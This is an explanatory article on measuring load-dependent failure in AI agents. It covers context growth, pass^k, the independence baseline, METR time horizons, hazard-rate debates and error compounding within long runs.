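# Load-dependent failure in AI agents: long tasks, long contexts, concurrent work and interruptions

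## What load means for an AI agent and how its effect is measured

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call until it has nothing left to do. Load means the demands on the agent, either at one moment or over a whole run. An agent might fix a bug nine times out of ten when it has no other work, but fix the same bug less often late in a three-hour session with two other requests waiting. Some of that drop may be a real decline in how well the agent works. Some may occur because a longer run has more steps that can fail, even if the chance of failure at each step stays the same.

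### One run of a coding agent

*Explore the context window*, part of the documentation for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, follows an example session event by event and gives representative sizes in tokens. A token is the unit in which a model processes text, typically a word or part of one.

The user types a 45-token request to fix a bug that gives people an authorisation error after their login renews. The model's input already contains 7,850 tokens. Most of these are standing instructions (4,200 tokens) and a file of the project's conventions (1,800). The rest include notes from earlier sessions and the names of available tools. All this text, plus whatever the run adds, is the agent's context.

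The harness is the software around the model that assembles and manages the context, supplies tools and runs the loop. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. The model on its own can only produce text. To read a file, it writes a tool request. The harness then opens the file and sends the model everything it sent before, with the file's contents added at the end, so the context keeps growing. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

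In the login example, the model reads four files (6,900 tokens) and searches the code for one name (600 tokens). It works out that the program cancels an old credential too early, edits the code, adds a test and runs the test suite. When it reports success, the context contains about 19,700 tokens.

The test run is a checkpoint, a point in a task where someone or something checks the work before the agent continues. A checkpoint can also involve a person: Willison, in *Building effective agents*, quotes Anthropic on agents that pause at checkpoints for human feedback. (Claude Code's own menus use the word differently, for a saved state that the user can go back to.)

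Next the user asks for a second fix, related to session timeouts, and tells Claude to delegate the research. Claude starts a subagent, another agent that does part of the work in a separate context. The subagent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token result. The main context grows by those 420 tokens and never contains the files.

Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once, including its own output. The window in this walkthrough is 200,000 tokens, and the session ends at only about 22,200. But an agent can make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, as Bolin points out, and may then run out of room. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the accumulated context with a shorter version, normally a summary that the model writes itself. In the example, the user triggers compaction by hand and the context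 shrinks to about 9,100 tokens. The summary keeps the user's requests, the file names and the errors so far, but the full tool outputs and the exact code are lost. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost too.

### The kinds of load

Several different demands are at work in this session, and an experimenter can in principle turn each of them up separately.

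| Kind of load | In the login example | A way to vary it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dependent steps | The edit relies on the diagnosis, and the diagnosis on the files | Lengthen the chain with equally easy steps, and trim the context to a constant length |
| Length of context | 7,850 tokens at the start, about 22,200 at the end | Pad the context with irrelevant text and leave the task as it is |
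| Number of simultaneous instructions or items | The conventions in the project's instruction file | Add further rules that do not conflict with the old ones |
| Number of pending tasks | The timeout fix, had it arrived together with the login bug | Put other tasks in the queue and score only the original one |
| Interruptions | A new message in the middle of an edit | Insert a message at a fixed step and compare with an undisturbed run |

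In ordinary use, these kinds of load increase together. Every tool call adds its output to the context, so a run with more steps also has a longer context. A second task adds its own steps, files and instructions. A run that lasts for hours is more likely to go through a compaction, and the user has more time to interrupt it. If an agent does well on ten-minute jobs and badly on three-hour ones, any of these could be the cause, and so could difficulty, since three-hour jobs tend to be harder.

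Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks, sorted into four bands by the time a person would need. Average success on a single attempt fell from 76.3% in the shortest band to 52.1% in the longest. But the bands contained different tasks, and human time was a poor guide to what the agent had to do. Document-processing jobs that take a person 45 to 60 minutes could need as few as 4 to 8 tool calls, whereas software jobs of the same human length needed 15 to 25. On a score that gives partial credit, software work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 across the bands and document work only from 0.74 to 0.71. The experiment shows that these models do worse on the longer tasks in this collection, but not how much of the drop comes from length, because nothing held difficulty fixed while length changed. For this reason, the comparisons in the right-hand column of the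 table change one kind of load and keep the task, and as far as possible everything else, the same.

### Scores for an agent working alone

The basic score is pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. Attempts at the same task vary because a model's output is sampled partly at random. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses, the score measures the model and the harness together, so it needs to be measured again if the harness changes.

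An agent can score a pass@1 of 50% by solving half its tasks every time or by solving every task half the time. To separate such cases, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the probability that all of k independent attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. This differs from pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which rises with k while pass^k falls. For one task with success rate $p$, pass^k is $p^k$, so an agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds on all three of three attempts 42% of the time.

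In practice nobody knows $p$, only that the agent succeeded $c$ times in $n$ attempts. Yao and colleagues therefore estimate pass^k as

$$\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. The tempting shortcut is to raise the observed rate $c/n$ to the power k, but Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that this comes out too high on average. For 18 successes in 20 attempts and k = 5, the formula gives 55% and the shortcut 59%.

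A worse mistake is to raise the average success rate over all tasks to the power of the number of attempts. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had 18 models attempt 507 business tasks, such as refunds and booking changes, twenty times each. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts, and it succeeded all twenty times on 47.5% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard for it, the second figure would have been $0.665^{20}$, or about 0.03%. Evidently this agent almost always gets many of the tasks right and often or always fails others. Kimi-K3 was not so far behind on single attempts, at 57.4%, but it succeeded all twenty times on only 17.6% of the tasks.

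Each attempt counted in pass^k starts afresh with nothing else going on, so a low score is a sign of inconsistency rather than an effect of load.

Per-step accuracy is the share of steps within an attempt that an agent does correctly. Measuring it requires tasks whose steps a grader can mark one by one. This is easy for a chain of additions but harder for programming, where two good solutions may share few steps.

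### The isolated reference

A load effect is a fall in a system's performance on the same tasks when only the load has changed. To measure it, an experimenter runs the system on the tasks one at a time, runs it on the same tasks under load, and subtracts the second score from the first. The score from the one-at-a-time runs is the isolated reference. The benchmark AOS-Bench (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has such a reference for coding tasks that arrive in a stream on one machine.

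"The same system" has to include the computer the agent runs on. Anthropic found that scores on SWE-bench, a widely used set of software repairs, were 1.54 percentage points higher when the agent had five times the memory. Time limits and the number of simultaneous runs can also change scores. Comparing tasks run one at a time on a server with ample resources to tasks run together on a server with limited resources therefore measures the server as well as the agent, which is a problem unless the study is about the shared machine.

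Chance also complicates measurement. Many papers report pass@1 from a single run, as *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) points out, and a difference of a few points between two single runs may be due to chance. More runs help only up to a point, because repeated attempts at the same task don't show how results vary across tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks with 20 attempts each. The correct standard error of the average for generalising to other tasks is 7.3 percentage points, but treating the 400 attempts as separate tasks gives only 2.5.

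Much of this uncertainty cancels when a load experiment uses the same tasks in both conditions. When Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of a model on 104 banking tasks, each version's average had a standard error of 3 points or more, but the average task-by-task difference had a standard error of only 1.2 points. For the same reason, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired tests to detect whether particular tasks become more or less reliable when the setting changes.

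### The independence baseline

Suppose a user hands an agent $n$ tasks and wants all of them done. Let $p_i$ be the agent's success rate on task $i$ alone. If load changes nothing, and success on one task makes success on another neither more nor less likely, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

This product is the independence baseline. For twenty tasks at 90% each, it is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, so the agent finishes the whole list about one time in eight, even though no task got harder. On average it still completes 18 of the 20, as its isolated scores predict. The drop from 90% on single tasks to 12% on the whole list is therefore not evidence of a load effect.

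A load effect appears as a lower score per task, a joint success rate below the baseline, or, often, both. If load cuts the success rate on each task from 90% to 84%, and failures remain independent, the chance of finishing all twenty drops from 12% to 3%. Both measures are worth checking because either effect can occur without the other. If the harness crashes under load in one run out of five and loses everything, but the other four runs go perfectly, the score per task falls from 90% to 80%, yet the agent finishes the full list 80% of the time, far above the 12% baseline. If the agent instead drops exactly two of the twenty tasks every time, it still scores 90% per task but never finishes the list.

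The baseline also requires each task's own success rate, which pass^k can't replace. If an agent always solves ten tasks and solves ten others 80% of the time, its average success rate is again 90%, and its chance of solving all twenty once each is $0.8^{10}$, or 11%. The pass^20 for the same tasks is 51%, because it averages each task's chance of succeeding twenty times in a row, and half of the tasks never fail.

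The same reasoning applies to steps within one task. If each step fails independently with probability $e$, and any failure ruins the result, the probability of success after $T$ steps is $(1-e)^T$. Khanal and colleagues compare this prediction with measured success rates. One of their models, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task amounts to four short ones in a row, the model should succeed on about 33% of long tasks, but it succeeded on 22.2%. They take such gaps as evidence that one error tends to lead to another.

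This conclusion seems premature. Most of the ten models do score below the predictions for medium tasks, but eight of them score above the predictions for long tasks. Mistral Small 3.2, for example, scores 62.6% on long tasks against a predicted 30% or so. The predictions are more likely to be at fault, because a long task in the collection is not equivalent to four short ones, and the study has no separate scores for the parts of a long task.

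### What could explain a fall

An agent may do worse under load for at least five reasons. It may have had more chances to fail, with the same failure rate at each step. It may have become worse at each step, for instance because models tend to make more errors once their context contains their own errors. It may have lost information it needed, as when compaction drops an instruction from the start of the session. It may have scheduled the work badly and never started tasks it could have solved. Or it may have run out of time on work that was going well.

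A curve of success against task length can't by itself show whether an agent performs worse as a task goes on. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and concluded that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer. That is probably right, but an agent with a constant, independent 90% chance of completing each step would also show a nonlinear decline, because its chance of completing all $n$ steps is $0.9^n$.

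## How the chance of success falls as tasks get longer

Small failure rates add up over a long task. If an agent does each of a task's $H$ dependent steps correctly with probability $r$, its per-step accuracy, the probabilities multiply as they do in the independence baseline:

$$P(\text{success}) = r^H.$$

An agent with 99% per-step accuracy therefore finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. The task length at which success falls to a level $s$ is $H = \ln s / \ln r$, where $r$ is the per-step accuracy. At 99% accuracy, success falls to 80% after 22 steps and to 50% after 69. It takes 693 steps to fall to 50% at 99.9% accuracy, and fewer than seven at 90%. This length is roughly proportional to one over the error rate, so improving accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task that the agent can finish half the time, though the improvement would be hard to detect on a test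 of single steps.

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from an error. Real tasks violate all three assumptions, and each violation affects the formula's accuracy differently.

If steps differ in difficulty, a single step can determine a task's success rate. A task with 99 trivial steps and one that the agent gets right 37% of the time has about the same success rate as a uniform chain of 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time. Adding a hundred more trivial steps to the first task would not change its success rate, but doubling the length of the uniform chain would cut its success rate to 13%.

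If errors cluster, the success rate is higher than $r^H$. For example, if 90 of 100 runs of 100 steps contain no errors and the other ten contain ten errors each, per-step accuracy is still 99%, but the success rate is 90%, because one error is enough to fail a run and the other nine make no difference.

Agents also complete more long tasks when they can recover from errors. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps but notices and repairs half of them, its effective error rate is 0.5% per step, and it completes 61% of 100-step tasks.

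The formula also keeps $r$ constant throughout the run, so it may overestimate the chance of success. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) advises planning for a lower chance than the formula predicts, because failures become more frequent as a run goes on.

### METR's time horizon

People can't count the steps in most real tasks, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%.

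Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR collects its data. The suite they analyse has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times professionals on each task, typically over about four attempts in total, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR used an expert's estimate. The agent also attempts each task, normally six times according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and a program scores the results.

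For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}},$$

where $S(t)$ is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a person time $t$, $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80%, which works out at $4^{-1/\beta}$ times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so its $\beta$ was about 1.

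A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon measures the length of a single task rather than the total amount of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since anyone could divide them among a thousand workers. A user therefore cannot infer directly from an agent's horizon what happens when ten separate two-hour jobs arrive together.

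Horizons have grown quickly. GPT-5, which METR added in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. By March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the suite has few long tasks, people have timed even fewer of them, and the strongest models now solve most of the suite. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged suite contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, only 5 of the 228 tasks were longer than 16 hours, and METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

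METR published a revised assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. The models were weaker at work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. A time horizon measured on tasks that a program can score may not carry over to such work.

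Even well within the range of the suite, the exact horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Taking people's failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon.

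### Constant hazard or declining hazard

Why should an agent that can do an eight-hour task fail at a 16-hour one, if the second is just two of the first in a row? Toby Ord of the University of Oxford put forward an answer: it may fail precisely because the longer task is two of the shorter ones. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, starts from the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next unit of task length given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is constant, success falls exponentially:

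$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

This is $r^H$ with $H$ measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. The 50% horizon becomes a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Ord fitted this curve to METR's data and judged that it did roughly as well as the logistic, with one parameter fewer. A possible explanation for the fit is that a long task is a series of subtasks that all have to succeed, and the agent is not very good at repairing earlier mistakes. People seemed to follow a different curve. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better at correcting their own mistakes, but Ord also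 pointed out that the people differed in ability, which alone could produce such a curve.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change with length:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

With $k = 1$ this is Ord's model. The hazard rate falls as length increases if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, with most around 0.6 in Ord's reading. The estimate for people was 0.37. The better fit alone would not have persuaded Ord, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but he was persuaded by the fact that $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate and wrote that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline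 as the task goes on".

The choice of curve makes a large difference away from the 50% point:

| Curve | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Success at twice the 50% horizon | Success at four times the 50% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is two hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard ($k = 1$) | 32% | 25% | 6% | 1 min 44 s |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ (agents) | 15% | 35% | 20% | 6 s |
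| Weibull, $k = 0.37$ (people) | 5% | 41% | 31% | under 0.1 s |

An agent with a lower $k$ does better on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. The published horizons fall between the first two rows. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon is 25% of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 it is 18%, based on the 25-minute 80% horizon that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays from METR. A single model's horizons are an unreliable guide to $k$, though. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a $k$ close to the human value, because its 50% horizon was long and its 80% horizon ordinary, but the fit gave it about the same $k$ as other agents, which puzzled him.

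The last column extrapolates to tasks far shorter than most in the suite, and a tenth of a second is not a meaningful length for a software task, so its figures aren't literal estimates. But the column does show how little the data constrain estimates of horizons at high reliability. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, since measuring them would require many more tasks, and very short ones. So someone who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time can't use its 50% horizon to decide how long a task to give it.

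### A claim that success falls faster

Khanal, Tao and Zhou's *Beyond pass@1* seems to conflict with a declining hazard. It concludes that reliability falls "super-linearly" with task duration, meaning faster than a constant failure rate at each step would predict, whereas a declining hazard would make reliability fall more slowly than that.

The study had 33 tasks for each combination of four length bands and three kinds of work (software, web research and document processing). Each of the ten models attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, a plain loop and one that added a notepad whose contents went into every prompt. After some losses, this came to 23,392 runs. On tasks of more than half an hour, the notepad lowered the scores of six models and made little difference to the other four.

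Khanal and colleagues' claim that success falls super-linearly depends on counting a long task as four short ones. But their short tasks take a person at most 5 minutes and their long tasks take 30 to 120, so a long task is at least six times as long as a short one. Raising each model's short-task success rate to the sixth power gives a predicted long-task rate, and all ten models succeed more often than predicted. For Qwen3 30B, their main example of a super-linear fall, the predicted rate is 19% and the actual rate is 22%.

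The averages follow the same pattern. Success in the plain loop drops by 16.5 percentage points between short tasks and tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, and by another 9.3 points on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, then rises slightly on tasks of more than two hours. The hazard, or failure rate per unit of human time, therefore declines steeply as tasks get longer, which agrees with Hamilton's fit. The disagreement comes from how many short tasks a long task is treated as equivalent to.

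Khanal and colleagues also report how often runs ended before the first subtask was complete. The share rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. They attribute this to errors that lead to further errors, but a run that fails on its first subtask has had the least opportunity for errors to accumulate. It seems more likely that the longer tasks began with harder subtasks. Each run also had a budget of 120,000 input tokens, so some failures on long tasks may be runs that the harness cut off.

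### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

METR's curve and the length bands in *Beyond pass@1* compare different tasks of different lengths. The one-hour point on METR's curve comes from one-hour tasks, and the four-hour point comes from other tasks that take four hours. Neither study checked how an agent was doing after one hour of a four-hour task. A declining hazard therefore doesn't show that an agent that has got through the first hour of a run is less likely to fail in the second.

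A mixture of easy and hard tasks shows why this matters. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a constant 90% chance of getting through each hour's worth of work on an easy task and a constant 40% chance on a hard one.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
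| 1 hour | 90% | 40% | 65% | 35% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 16% | 48.5% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 6% | 40% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 3% | 34% | 14% |

The last column compares each success rate with the one above it. Success on all tasks falls from 65% at one hour to 48.5% at two, a relative drop of 25%, which is the apparent hazard in the second hour. By the fourth hour, the apparent hazard is down to 14%. It falls even though no task gets safer as the agent proceeds, because easy tasks make up more of the successes as length increases, 69% at one hour and 92% at three. The combined hazard therefore moves towards the 10% hazard of the easy tasks.

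Ord raised this possibility himself in a footnote to his 2025 essay. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if tasks differ in difficulty and the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve with shape $k$, a combined Weibull curve with shape 0.6 is compatible with any $k$ from 0.6 upwards. The hazard during each task falls if $k$ is 0.6, stays constant if it is 1, and rises if it is 2. The same range of possibilities exists for METR's logistic curve, with $\beta$ as the lower limit. More data of the same kind would not narrow the range, because all these possibilities produce exactly the same curve. In one of Zhao's simulations, tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty gave a fitted shape of 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that convinced Ord.

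Tasks of the same length in METR's suite differ a great deal in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is around GPT-5's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across 26 models: 83% of the sets of repeated attempts are all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if human time were all that mattered.

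Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. According to Nguyen and Fithian, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, and then climbs steadily. If the hazard were constant, a model that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of half-hour ones. Nearly flat difficulty over this range lowers the apparent hazard, but it doesn't mean that agents stop making mistakes after the second minute.

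### What repeated attempts can add

Repeated attempts at the same task hold its difficulty fixed, so they provide information that the combined curve lacks. In the mixture above, two separate attempts at the same one-hour task both succeed 81% of the time if the task is easy and 16% if it is hard, or 48.5% on average. Single attempts at two-hour tasks succeed at exactly the same rate because, with a constant hazard, getting through one hour twice is as likely as getting through two hours once.

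Zhao turns this into a test that compares two task lengths. The second is the length at which single attempts succeed as often as both attempts in a pair do at the first. If the hazard within tasks is constant, the second length is twice the first. In general it is $2^{1/k}$ times the first, so the factor is larger than two if the hazard falls within tasks and smaller if it rises.

The test shows no sign of a declining hazard within tasks in METR's two public releases of run data. No model's 95% interval lies wholly on the declining side in any of the main analyses. The intervals for the five strongest models in the older release lie wholly on the rising side, even when Zhao uses only pairs of runs from different batches. Runs that start together in a batch may share a technical fault, and their agreement would then look like a rising hazard.

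The results for the newer release are less clear. In the main analysis, nine of its ten strongest models have intervals on the rising side. When Zhao includes only tasks whose times were measured from people completing them, not estimated, none of the ten has an interval on that side.

This is reason enough to drop the conclusion that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but it doesn't show that they become more likely to fail. The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which METR never set out to ensure. It also treats a one-hour task as if it were the first hour of a longer one. Zhao points out that if the difficulty of tasks for agents grows faster than the time people need, the data would look the same as if errors compounded within each run. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to give the same agent the same task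 at several lengths and run each version repeatedly.

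## How errors build up within a single run

An agent could make more mistakes at step 100 than at step 1 for several reasons. It might still be using a wrong value from step 40. Its earlier mistakes might make new ones more likely. The later steps might be harder, or the context might have grown too long for the model to use well. A count of wrong steps doesn't show which of these reasons apply, so the most useful experiments keep every step equally easy and control what the context contains.

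### A hundred easy additions

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and replies with the new running total. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), it only has to carry out the steps. The first experiments used seven open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

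All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Over long runs, the models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. They had trouble when they had to do both and keep a total.

Sinha and colleagues scored each turn against the model's own previous total. If that total was already 7 too high and the model added the next number correctly, the turn counted as correct. Earlier mistakes therefore weren't counted again in later turns, but accuracy per turn still fell as the run went on.

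To find out why accuracy fell over a run, the researchers wrote the earlier turns themselves, with a chosen share of wrong answers, and tested the models at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at turn 1 even when the history contained no errors, so that drop must come from the length of the context. It was lower still when a history of the same length contained errors, so the errors must be responsible for the further drop. This second effect is called self-conditioning, which means that a model makes more errors when its context already contains its own errors.

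Larger models were more accurate over many turns. Three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a large Qwen3) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But they were still prone to self-conditioning, if anything more so than smaller models. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and after a long list of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

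### What thinking changes

Developers use reinforcement learning to train thinking models to write out their reasoning before they answer. The Qwen3 thinking models did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. Leaving the reasoning from earlier turns out of the context may also help, because the model then reasons about each turn afresh.

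Other remedies helped less. When Sinha and colleagues prompted ordinary models to reason step by step, accuracy still fell as the share of injected errors rose. Telling models to recheck the previous total on every turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Deleting old turns worked better, but only because the running-sum task needs nothing from earlier turns except the latest total.

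Thinking also increases how much a model can do in a single reply. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, while DeepSeek-V3, which answered without thinking first, could add no more than six.

Errors can also spread within a model's reasoning, so thinking does not always stop them. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found errors in 3.1% of reasoning steps that followed a correct step and 8.9% of those that followed an error. According to *FoE* (2026), models reuse wrong intermediate results, and their later "corrections" often change the wording but keep the mistake. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, but ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions. Thinking therefore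 seems to protect a model better from wrong answers in earlier turns than from mistakes in its current reasoning.

### Whether the same work gets harder to do

A fall in overall accuracy can hide parts of the work that don't get worse. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave Qwen3 8B, with thinking off, 400 records one at a time. For each record the model had to increase a counter by one, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and flag any code it had already seen. Over 20 runs, the chance of a first error in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. The counter was right on all 8,000 steps. The error rate for codes and sums stayed between 0.37% and 0.49%, though Serval can't exclude a modest rise.

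The model missed duplicates from 5 or 40 records back about as often late in the run as early on. The additional errors were missed duplicates from 150 or 300 records back, which can only occur late, and new codes wrongly reported as old. So even the rise in duplicate errors doesn't show that the model got worse at the same job. Late in the run, it had both more codes to confuse and a longer context, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

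Serval then changed one of the model's answers so that the counter was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned to the correct count within two steps. One mistake can make the rest of a run wrong without any decline in the model's accuracy. Without the true count, every number after the change was wrong, but the model made no further errors by the scoring rule of Sinha and colleagues because it correctly added one each time.

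*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports that mean accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last. The study analysed 10,664 runs in which nine models kept account balances, tracked a variable, edited a string or followed a hidden chain of links with tool calls. In tasks like these, a wrong balance or letter makes later results wrong even if the model carries out every later operation correctly. The first error typically came about a third of the way through a run, and the models rarely recovered, so inherited mistakes could explain much of the fall in accuracy.

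The nine models were also old or small, so their results don't describe current agents. They included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Seven of them always followed a chain of two links, but none followed a chain of 16 more than a third of the time.

In a more informative comparison, the models received the same operations one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history and a carried-over state, or all in one message. Each doubling in the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history, by half with the shortened history, and by about a third with everything in one message. The full-history and single-message results are statistically indistinguishable. The study goes too far in concluding that the number of steps drives the decline and the length of the context does not, because the tasks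 had at most 32 operations and their contexts were never very long. Shortening the history also removed the models' own earlier reasoning. Cutting context helped in the running-sum task, where it mainly removed errors, but hurt here, probably because it removed something the models needed.

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents its result as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors in long chains of dependent steps. It had models compute MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 dependent tool calls. Serval reports that the models lost track of the current round number, which they tracked only implicitly, while Serval's own counter, which the model wrote down at every step, stayed accurate.

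### One mistake after another in real tasks

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and other models. A step counted as wrong if the agent's decision was mistaken given the evidence it had at the time and led away from a solution. In software repair, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. In tasks at a computer terminal, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

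Some of this gap would exist even if no error caused another. Suppose that 95% of runs have a 2% chance of an error at each step, and the other 5%, on tasks beyond the agent's ability, have a 50% chance. Across all runs, an error follows 3.3% of correct steps and 29% of wrong ones. The rate is higher after a wrong step because a run with an error is more likely to be on a hard task.

Even if the whole gap were causal, it would not make an agent steadily worse. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong, the error rate $e$ in software repair settles where

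$$e = 0.030\,(1-e) + 0.404\,e,$$

which gives 4.8%. Starting from 3.0%, an agent would get there within about five steps, and step 100 would be as reliable as step 10. For errors to go on becoming more frequent, a longer stretch of history has to matter, as it did in the running-sum task, or the later work has to be harder.

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looks for the same kind of chain in agents' choice of tools. The data come from 22 models that each attempted 108 office, web and software tasks three times. Lee calls a tool canonical for a task if more than half of the successful runs used it, leaving out runs by the same family of models. A run's adherence to the canonical set is

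$$A = \frac{|T \cap C|}{|T \cup C|},$$

where $T$ is the set of tools that the run used and $C$ the canonical set. Lee compares successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain a difference. The successful runs had slightly higher adherence, by 0.06 on average.

Within a run, one unusual choice tends to be followed by another. After a call to a non-canonical tool, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be non-canonical too, against a base rate of 18.1%. Lee compares calls within the same run, so a mix of easy and hard tasks can't produce this result. But agents often call the same tool several times in a row, for example to read several pages, so one unusual choice may count as several. The effect was also almost as strong in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7).

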